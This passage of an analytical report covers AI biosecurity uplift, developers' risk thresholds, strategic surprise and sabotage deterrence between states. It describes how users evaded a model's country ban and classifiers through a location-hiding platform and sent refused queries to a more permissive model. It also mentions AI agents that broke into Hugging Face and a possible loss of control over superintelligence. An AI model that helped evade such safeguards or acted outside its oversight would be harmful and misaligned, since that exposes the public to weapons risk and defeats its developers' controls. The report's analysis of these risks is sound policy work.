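One explanation for the result is that novices lack practical skill, which a chatbot cannot give them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that wrong advice was also a cause. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before the physical work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join, which they could do entirely on a computer.

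The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

| Who counts as having had a chance | Succeeded | Success rate |
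|---|---|---|
| Everyone whose order included the right pieces | 12 of 56 | 21% |
| Only those who used the right pieces and method | 12 of 29 | 41% |

The physical work therefore looks about half as difficult as before. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift.

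However, the 41% may be too high. People who chose the right pieces may have been generally more capable, so the others might not have done as well at the bench even with perfect advice. The reanalysis also covers only one of the three core tasks. Better advice should help most with tasks that participants can get wrong when planning, and may help less with those that depend on practice.

By early November 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the main evidence about hands-on work comes from models more than a year old. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running such trials with more capable models.

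### What forecasters expected

Specialists and superforecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did in the trial. On average, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and were wrong about which would do better, though with only nine successes in total, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

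According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters also thought that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase in likelihood makes sense if other barriers remain, such as the difficulty of getting materials and a lack of intent to cause an outbreak.

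The size of the risk after a doubling also depends on the starting level. If the yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak were 0.2% (an invented figure), it would rise to 0.4%. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers. This agreement may partly reflect shared information or reluctance to stand apart from the group, so it should not make us much more confident that the estimates are right.

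### How developers grade their own models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help to more capable groups, such as expert teams. OpenAI's "High" level is similar to CB-1 and covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

A company may apply the safeguards for one of these levels without having shown that its model reaches it. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Saying that this cannot be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying that the models can do it, and news reports can easily blur the two.

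Anthropic has since also become less sure that its models would give experts little help. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests clearly put its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that the company can no longer give the same assurance about current models. Anthropic released one of these, Claude Fable 5, with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use biological questions.

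Developers set these thresholds, choose the tests and decide whether a model has passed. Many of their human trials have also been small. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to judge it safe, but it may also gain from describing the model as powerful enough to be dangerous. As with Mythos Preview, the restrictions are more convincing than the ratings because they cost the company sales. But outsiders would need access to the unrestricted models to check whether the restrictions are too strict or too loose.

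Some independent specialists are fairly reassuring for now. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on safeguards, said in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that biological AI was advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Guerra is more concerned about open biological tools and data than about those that drug companies keep private.

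### What users have tried to do

Real use is the closest evidence to an actual attack, though it is hard to interpret. Anthropic describes five cases from 2026 in which researchers used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons:

- **Chikungunya virus.** In May, Claude's safety classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to make this mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute.
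- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones, which mostly helped with study design and data analysis.
- **Orthopoxviruses.** A user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how this family of viruses, which includes smallpox, evades immunity. It took about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it because the project focused on weakening a virus.
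- **Venoms.** A researcher in a state-supported programme built a system for designing molecules based on animal venoms. The stated aim was to find medicines, but some of the molecules could paralyse people.
- **Toxins.** A researcher in a national programme redesigned several toxins on a computer, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it says the cases do not show an imminent threat. All five cases involved people who evaded its ban on use in certain countries, so "misuse" partly means breaking the company's access rules. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

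Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, reads more into the case of the bird flu researcher. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), he writes that someone was asking an AI model how the virus becomes able to spread between people. The worry is plausible, but the same research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot judge which reading is more likely.

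The cases are more informative about safeguards. In the chikungunya case, the researchers reached Claude through a platform that concealed their location. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The operator also set up a competitor's more permissive model to receive the questions that Claude would refuse. One company's refusal may therefore do little if another company offers a model nearly as good.

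The venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were trained researchers working on new molecules that might also be medicines. Anthropic concludes that companies need to check who their users are, because filters cannot reliably separate good purposes from bad ones.

Ordinary users have asked dangerous questions too. Herald Business reports in *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* that biology and terrorism experts reviewed ChatGPT conversations for the Wall Street Journal and judged some answers accurate and simple enough for someone with high-school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to US law enforcement, and no US law required it to. The laboratory trial gives some reason for caution about the experts' judgment, because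 a novice may still fail to carry out instructions that an expert finds clear.

### Is physical work still the limit?

Sceptics argue that an attacker would still have to work with living material. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works, because someone has to figure out why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Panjabi adds that an attacker also needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and he thinks AI has not yet removed those barriers.

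Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for several skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, within days under supervision or within weeks alone, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience gives weak protection.

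The trial supports part of their argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group did it without a teacher or AI. Nine of the 153 novices (about 6%) completed all three core tasks, and a determined attacker needs to be only one of the few who succeed. The other 94% did not finish them in eight weeks, even in a fully equipped laboratory, which is a strong point for the sceptics.

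History also suggests that lack of knowledge was only one obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed partly because the cult released anthrax from a vaccine strain, which is close to harmless. Good advice might have prevented that mistake. The cult's chemists knew how to make the nerve agent sarin, but the cult still could not get its large factory to work reliably, and the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure. An AI system might have suggested repairs, but people would still have had to build and run the plant.

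Unlike the cult, the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science, according to Anthropic. Expertise in such a programme belongs to the organisation as well as to individuals, and colleagues can correct one another's mistakes. AI could fill the role of some of those colleagues for a small group. The virology test measures the ability to diagnose failed experiments, and models have improved greatly on that test since the trial, so the sceptics' argument about expert judgement is weaker than it was in 2025.

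Their argument about materials and equipment has held up better, partly because it does not depend on how well a model answers questions. The trial could not test this argument because the researchers supplied the materials and equipment. The most defensible reading is that AI in mid-2025 gave novices modest help with laboratory work at best. Current models probably give more, but nobody has measured how much.

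Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in their trial, but they had excluded anyone with substantial laboratory experience. All five of Anthropic's cases involved working scientists, for whom a lack of practical skill may not be much of an obstacle.

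## How an AI advance could take a state by surprise

Research on strategic surprise began with military attacks, above all Japan's attack on the US fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, found that American officials had many of the clues, but these were spread across separate agencies. Some signals got lost among others that pointed to a Japanese move southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some reports, and secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her explanation of the surprise as a failure to see the signals amid the noise.

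According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), the US Navy issued a war warning ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor but did not share it with Army intelligence in Hawaii. About an hour before the bombs fell, radar operators on Oahu reported approaching aircraft. The officer on duty took the aircraft for American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He worried less about unskilled analysts than about "a poverty of expectations", the habit of watching for familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

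Better intelligence may not prevent such surprises. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because leaders often dismiss correct estimates. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion in 1941 but thought he could avert it by avoiding any defensive step that might look provocative. American and British intelligence agencies warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but Copple notes that it still surprised France and Germany because they refused to believe that Putin was serious.

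False alarms make later warnings harder to believe. Betts reports that Israel's military command thought an Egyptian attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. The chief of staff had wrongly expected an attack in May, and by October he had too little credibility left to persuade his colleagues. Even a good warning can look like a false alarm, since an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack. People who warn of an AI breakthrough risk the same loss of credibility if it comes two years later than they predicted.

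A technology can also surprise a state without being used in an attack. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Both superpowers had announced plans for satellites two years earlier, but the launch still shocked Americans, because a rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. Four months later, having just launched its own satellite, the US government founded the agency now called DARPA to guard against further technological surprises.

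### When surprise does damage

Sputnik caused a shock and little direct harm because the United States had time to respond. Surprise does damage when warning time is shorter than response time:

*W* < *R*

*W* is the time between the first usable sign of a threat and the harm. *R* is the time a government needs to believe the sign, choose a countermeasure and make it work.

Israel's plans in 1973 relied on 48 hours of warning to call up the reserves and move them to the border. According to Copple, Egypt had held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, so troops gathering there looked normal. Israeli analysts were also watching for signs that Egypt was preparing a large bombing campaign, which it had decided not to attempt. Although senior commanders had seen signs of war for months, they understood what was happening only on 5 October, which left them less than a day of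 usable warning. They began a partial call-up on the morning of the 6th, the day Egypt attacked.

Copple concludes that armed forces should stop making plans that depend on unmistakable warning, and act on ambiguous signs and on what a rival is ready to do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes the analyst's side of this problem as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. In the simplest case, if a response costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth making when the probability of attack *p* satisfies

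*p* > *C* / *L*

If the loss from a surprise would be 50 times the cost of responding to a warning, a government should act on any probability above 2%. But up to 49 of every 50 alarms could then be false, and leaders who remember the false ones may ignore the real one. Cheap preparations that a state can leave in place, such as backup communications, partly avoid this problem because nobody has to raise an alarm to justify them.

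An AI advance could make *W* too short or *R* too long in four ways: a rival suddenly gains a weapon, a rival adopts common technology faster than the state does, the state misjudges AI made by its own companies, or AI changes faster than the state's procurement and planning can adapt.

### A sudden weapon

In the most dramatic case, which Mitre described to the Senate, a cyber strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. Satellites and inspectors have some chance of finding the plants a new nuclear programme needs, but a rival might develop a cyber weapon inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

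*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, treats strategic surprise as one of the main open questions about AI. If AI can make important discoveries in a data centre that outsiders can barely observe, many traditional warning signs will lose their value. Governments have hidden important discoveries before. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public key cryptography years before it appeared in the open literature.

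AI may also make it much cheaper to search for such discoveries. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), gives the example of six mathematicians looking for a new way to factor large numbers, which would help break some codes. If each earns $20,000 a month and the team has one promising idea a year, that idea costs more than $1 million. The paper estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar each. The AI's ideas would be better value even if each were a million times less likely to work.

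The comparison has a weakness, because a thousand variations on a hopeless approach are useless however little they cost. It also applies only where answers are easy to check. A proposed factoring method can be tested on a computer, but a new way of detecting submarines eventually needs a trial at sea, which others might notice.

Outsiders could see that a rival was building data centres and buying chips, though not what it was using them for. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so a jump in the published scores of the rival's public models may point to a similar jump in unpublished abilities. Defenders may also find traces of a planned cyber attack, because the attacker usually has to break into the target's networks before the day of the strike.

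A lasting gain would probably require more than a cyber strike. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that a country's military communications would be disabled only temporarily, so an attacker who wanted to remove the country's nuclear forces would then have to use physical force or overthrow its government. Preparations for either are easier to detect than computer code.

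A code-breaking machine can threaten some secrets before it exists, because a rival can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Suppose the machine is 12 years away, agencies need 8 years to change their encryption, and their secrets must last for 20. A message sent just before the change would have to stay secret until year 28, but the rival could read it in year 12. To prevent this, the agencies would have had to start changing their encryption 16 years ago. The public had very early warning of this threat, because the mathematician Peter Shor published his code-breaking algorithm for quantum computers in 1994. The US standards agency announced a competition to find replacement encryption methods about two decades later.

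### Faster adoption

A rival could also gain an advantage from technology that everyone can buy. Mitre's claim that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it comes from Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads slowly when it is expensive or when armed forces have to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise. Britain pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies used them much more effectively in the Second World War.

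AI fits this argument well because armed forces can rent a powerful model fairly cheaply but may have to change how they plan, train and command to benefit from it. Pruet and colleagues note that factories faced a similar problem with electricity. At first, owners just replaced their central steam engines with electric power, and missed most of the benefit. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told the OpenAI researchers that AI's military effect depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an organisation that cannot absorb it to a diner whose jaw is wired shut.

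Much of the best technology now comes from companies that sell to many customers, so a large defence research budget gives a state less of a head start than it used to. In 2016 the US government spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development, more than seven times the combined total of the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 2024 private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

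Adoption leaves many visible signs, including contracts, exercises, new units and changes in training. These signs may appear over years, but each is small, and leaders may never reach a point where they feel they have to act. Drones were no secret when Azerbaijan used them to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, an example Fearon gives.

Pruet and colleagues propose a measure that would help estimate response time. They call it compute mobilization latency, the time between a political decision to use a country's computing power for a national purpose and when that capacity is ready. A country with twice as many chips as its rival may be worse placed in a two-week crisis if it needs three months to redirect them.

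### Misjudging AI made at home

A government may be surprised by a company in its own capital. Mitre imagines an American laboratory, or one like it, announcing a model equal to a million top programmers. The government would learn of it at the same time as everyone else.

More public evidence would usually precede an AI advance than the other cases, because companies publish test results and safety reports and want customers to know what their products can do. But it is hard to know which evidence to believe. The retired general Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another of their experts described the problem as a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information, which is close to what Betts found in older cases.

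Tests can also understate what a model can do. Many current models perform better when they have more computing power to reason with, so a model that fails to solve a problem in one test may be able to solve it with a hundred times as much computing power. A government that tested a model with too little could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that even a developer with access to all the evidence can miss a warning. The alert about the agents' message board came about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. That left staff ample time to stop a test, but the company did not recognise the danger soon enough.

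Governments also face the problem Wohlstetter described, in which information is scattered among people who do not share it. Each company knows about its own unreleased models, and intelligence agencies know something about foreign ones, but trade secrets and classification rules make it hard to combine what they know. A limited release, like Anthropic's of Mythos Preview, can give governments more warning because they learn about an ability before most attackers can use it.

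### Change that outruns procurement

The Los Alamos paper is mainly about response time. Generous and colleagues argue that defence planning has relied on weapons development keeping pace with scientific progress. Planners design a weapon for the science they expect during its life. If AI speeds up science but not weapons development, the weapon may be obsolete before it is ready.

The main example is the Columbia class, the next generation of American submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years.

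In the OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues take this further by imagining that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, putting it about 50 years beyond where planners had expected it to be when the last submarines retired. The last of the twelve planned boats would still not have gone on its first deployment in 2040.

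The calculation is correct, but the conclusion generously assumes that a good way to find submarines exists and that a rival could put it to use quickly. Such a method may not exist, however fast research becomes, because seawater limits what any sensor can detect. A rival would also have to build the sensors, place them across large areas of ocean and connect them to weapons. Fearon stresses that factories, production and training nearly always come between an idea and its military use. These delays would give the submarines' owner some warning.

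But they might not give enough time to respond. If a rival needed six years to build such a network and the United States needed eleven to build a different kind of submarine, the United States could watch the whole project and still be late. Better spying would not solve that problem. The practical remedies are to design weapons that are easier to modify, which would shorten the response, or to keep several kinds of deterrent so that one discovery cannot defeat them all. Generous and colleagues favour the second approach but admit it could set off a destabilising arms race.

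Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so neither independently supports the other. Both also come from organisations with something to gain. The Los Alamos paper recommends a large new AI facility for the national laboratories, and OpenAI sells AI to governments. The papers' figures on how long submarines and warheads take to produce are the strongest part of the case, because they do not depend on any forecast about AI.

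### What a lead is worth

Talk of a race can suggest that whoever is ahead in AI is ahead in everything. A simple calculation shows how large a lead can look. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *t* months gives the leader an advantage of

2^(*t*/*d*)

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
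| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

With the faster doubling time, a four-month lead is one doubling and a twelve-month lead is three, or a factor of eight. If the follower's best model could complete two-hour tasks, the best model of a leader twelve months ahead could complete sixteen-hour tasks at the same success rate.

An eightfold lead in task length could bring much less than an eightfold lead in military power. Task length is usually measured at a 50% success rate, which is far too low for most weapons. An operation that required ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts if the failures were independent.

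Much military work also doesn't depend on the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose a new weapon takes 60 months, 10 for design and 50 for building, testing and training. AI that made the design work eight times faster would cut the total to 51.25 months, a saving of about 15%.

A rival that gets an AI ability later can still be first to build a weapon with it if it adopts the technology faster. If the leader needs 36 months to turn a new AI ability into a working weapon, and a rival gets the same ability a year later but needs only 20 months, the rival's weapon will be ready in month 32, four months before the leader's.

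But a small lead could sometimes matter more than these examples suggest. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps, which are moves that look attractive until someone thinks far enough ahead. Suppose a side has to plan at least twelve decisions ahead to see a trap. A side that can plan fourteen ahead could set it for a side that can plan only ten ahead, and being able to plan 28 ahead would add nothing for that trap. The value of a lead therefore depends on whether it crosses a threshold, and nobody knows where most of the thresholds are.

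### Would a lead be decisive?

The strongest claim about AI leads is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could impose its will on all its rivals. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine and collect statements of it by its supporters. Once someone has built a sufficiently advanced AI, the argument has four premises:

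1. AI takes over the work of improving AI, and the leader pulls further ahead.
2. The leader turns its better AI into much better weapons.
3. Those weapons can defeat every rival's defences, including nuclear retaliation.
4. The leader keeps control of its AI and uses the advantage before it fades.

A leader in AI increases its relative lead only if better AI makes its progress faster than its rival's. If both sides double their capability every four months, the ratio between them stays the same. But a leader that starts with twice its rival's capability and doubles it every two months, while the rival takes four, would have 16 times the rival's capability after a year. Outsiders might not see this gap if the leader kept its best models private.

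So far there is little sign of a runaway lead. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues wrote that only a few countries produced frontier models but that many groups were not far behind. This is a reason to doubt that leads become permanent by themselves, though it does not refute the prediction, because AI had not yet taken over AI research.

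Better weapons are more plausible, though Horowitz's work on adoption suggests that they would arrive slowly and that the inventor might not benefit most. Fearon adds that some obstacles would remain at any level of intelligence. For example, a general's line of attack is unpredictable if the general chooses it by tossing a coin. Building a new weapon also requires thousands of decisions by people who disagree and have information that others lack.

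The premise about nuclear retaliation seems the weakest. It requires the nearly perfect disarming strike or defence that Fearon doubts. Suppose a rival has 20 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 20 is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

That leaves an 18% chance that at least one survives. With 100 launchers, the chance would be about 63%. One flaw in a shared communications system could disable many launchers together, so their chances of survival would not be independent. But without a realistic test, the attacker could not know whether its 99% estimate was right.

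Defenders can also respond in many ways. Fearon lists decoys, mobile launchers, bombers kept in the air, and control systems cut off from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. Nuclear weapons can also protect a state that is far weaker overall. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make invading it extremely dangerous.

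Generous and colleagues are less confident about defences. They are not sure any credible modification would protect present nuclear forces from weaknesses that AI discovers, and they doubt that changes taking a decade could keep up. Fearon's countermeasures would take very different amounts of time. A state could disperse its bombers in a crisis, but it would need years to develop a new torpedo. His case is therefore strongest for a state that already has several kinds of nuclear forces and weaker for one that relies on a few submarines. If someone demonstrated a way to track submarines reliably across whole oceans, his case would need serious revision.

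The leader would also have to keep control of its own superintelligence, and many people who expect superintelligence soon think it could not. Amadori and colleagues treat disagreement on this point as the main difference between those who expect one state to dominate and those who expect human extinction. They add that it is unclear whether the winning state would remain stable internally.

Together, the premises give little reason to assume that the first state to reach some AI milestone will dominate the rest. A more limited advantage is more plausible. Fearon thinks, for example, that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. That would be a strategic surprise with enormous consequences even if every nuclear deterrent survived. A state might also act on a mistaken belief that its rival is about to win, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's project.

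### Have AI advances surprised people so far?

Experts have underestimated AI several times. Pruet and colleagues recall that AlphaGo reached superhuman play at the board game Go in 2016, far earlier than many knowledgeable people had thought possible. Generous and colleagues compare three scientific advances with what an analyst would have predicted from earlier trends.

| Field | Earlier pace | What AI achieved | When the earlier pace would have got there |
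|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016 | Accuracy close to laboratory measurement | The 2070s |
| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | A speed-up of 45,000 times | 2045 |
| New materials | About 2,500 new stable compounds a year | Nearly 400,000 predicted compounds | After more than a century |

These examples show that a trend can break suddenly, but Generous and colleagues chose them because AI had succeeded. A fair estimate of how often analysts would be surprised must also include fields where AI made little difference. The achievements also differ in military value. For example, it would take much more work to turn a compound that a computer predicts will be stable into a new kind of tank armour.

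Forecasters have also overestimated AI, for example by expecting it to help novices in the laboratory trial much more than it did. AI has perhaps been most surprising on problems that computers can solve and check on their own, and less so on tasks that require physical work. If that pattern holds, planners should expect the shortest warning for cyber attack and code-breaking, and more warning for weapons that have to be manufactured.

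Cyber attack is already the clearest case. Pruet and colleagues use it as an example of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily good at a few things and ordinary at others. Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face both support this. But breaking into one company is much easier than disabling all of a major power's military networks at once.

As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They warned against taking comfort from this, because a country with such a breakthrough would hide it. That is true, but there would also be no sign of a breakthrough if no country had made one. Their proposed experiment would provide stronger evidence. The national laboratories would have large numbers of AI agents look for weaknesses in American defences. If a serious search found none, there would be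 less reason to fear that a rival's agents had found one.

The strongest reason to expect some warning is that AI companies make money by selling their models. Pruet and colleagues estimate that about one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, so millions of people soon start looking for uses and faults in most new abilities. This source of warning is missing for models that companies have not released, like the one behind most of the agents in the July incident.

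Slow adoption of AI is only partly reassuring, because it gives a state more warning when a rival's army is slow but delays the state's response when its own army is. Pruet and colleagues argue that much of the dispute over when far more capable AI will arrive is now about whether it will take two years or ten, and that either is short compared with the time security institutions need to change. Even the ten-year forecast would leave too little time to build a submarine that takes eleven years. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, likewise want governments to plan for AGI without waiting for agreement on when it will arrive.

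## Whether fear of a rival's advance leads to sabotage or stable deterrence

A state that fears a rival's new technology may try to stop it before it is ready. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues cite both cases and expect AI to provoke similar thinking.

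Hendrycks and colleagues also think fear of a rival's advance could keep the peace. In March 2025 they proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state tries to dominate the others through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals would have reason to interfere because a leading state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default situation, since states can already spy on and damage one another's AI projects. Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage is credible, or that deterrence would be stable even if it were.

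### From detection to attack

A state would first have to discover its rival's AI project through spies, satellites or inspections. It could then warn the rival and demand more information. If that failed, it might interfere covertly, so that the rival's AI performed worse than expected for no obvious reason. An open cyberattack would be more serious, and a physical attack on data centres or power plants would be more serious still. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, though a desperate state might even threaten targets unrelated to AI.

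They want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attempt to halt one project for the start of a war. They would also put data centres far from cities, where an attack would endanger fewer people, and discourage states from burying them. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Their precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable.

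The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Because this could quickly widen a small lead, a rival that had tolerated the gap might feel it had to act.

### When an attack pays

Sabotage differs from most responses to a warning because the other side may hit back. A state has reason to attack when the expected loss it would avert exceeds the expected cost of the attack and of retaliation:

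*p* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *R*

- *p* is the chance that the rival's project, if left alone, would lead to disaster for the attacker.
- *s* is the chance that an attack would prevent the disaster.
- *L* is the loss the disaster would cause.
- *C* is the direct cost of the attack, including any secret methods it gives away.
- *r* is the chance of retaliation.
- *R* is the loss that retaliation would cause.

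The first row of the table uses the invented values *p* = 0.1, *s* = 0.4, *L* = 1,000, *C* = 5, *r* = 0.2 and *R* = 300. Each later row changes one of them.

| Change | Expected loss averted | Expected cost | Reason to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 65 | No |
| *p* rises to 0.3 | 120 | 65 | Yes |
| *s* rises to 0.8 | 80 | 65 | Yes |
| *L* rises to 2,000 | 80 | 65 | Yes |
| *C* falls to 0 | 40 | 60 | No |
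| *r* falls to 0.05 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| *R* falls to 100 | 40 | 25 | Yes |

The direct cost hardly matters here because the fear of retaliation is much larger. Sabotage that nobody can trace lowers *r*, which makes the threat more believable but also makes an attack more tempting. Most changes that strengthen the threat have both effects.

The threat therefore keeps the peace only if *p* depends on what the rival does. With the other variables at their starting values, an attack is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 16%. Suppose an ordinary AI project carries a 5% chance of disaster for the attacker and a bid for dominance carries 50%. A state that can tell the two apart will attack only a bid for dominance, so its rival has a good reason not to make one.

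Suppose the state cannot tell them apart and thinks there is a one in three chance that it is looking at a bid. Its estimate of *p* is then 20%, and it attacks, although two times out of three it will hit an ordinary project. Restraint no longer protects the rival from attack, so the rival loses its main reason to hold back.

Timing can make this worse. If a rival starts moving its data centres underground, *s* will soon fall, so a state that might have waited for better intelligence has a reason to strike while it still can. That supports Hendrycks and colleagues' advice against fortification. But attacking a well-protected project achieves little, so fortification may be most dangerous while it is under way.

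### Can rivals recognise a dangerous project?

The largest AI data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a well-funded state to learn what goes on inside. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, cites RAND experts who similarly judge that the leading companies are years away from reliably keeping out skilled state attackers.

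The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' AI projects are hard to observe reliably. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might spread their work over many sites or conceal it. Even when a project is in the open, outsiders may struggle to judge how dangerous its AI is.

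A state can also see the evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China could watch an American project closely and still fail to see why it mattered, which would be another case of what Schelling called a poverty of expectations.

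Finding a project looks easier than telling whether it is dangerous or ordinary work. The same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. Brundage doubts that outside signs alone would show how a developer is using them, but he thinks inspectors could track how much computing power is accounted for. A chip can do only so many calculations a second. If a company had 100,000 chips and could prove what 95,000 of them were doing, inspectors would know that at most 5% of its computing power was available for a secret project.

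Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems inspect a developer's code on site and report only whether the work broke an agreement, which would protect trade secrets. They admit this is speculative. Inspections would also require the rival's cooperation, so they would help least in a crisis between states that had stopped talking.

### Can sabotage buy enough time?

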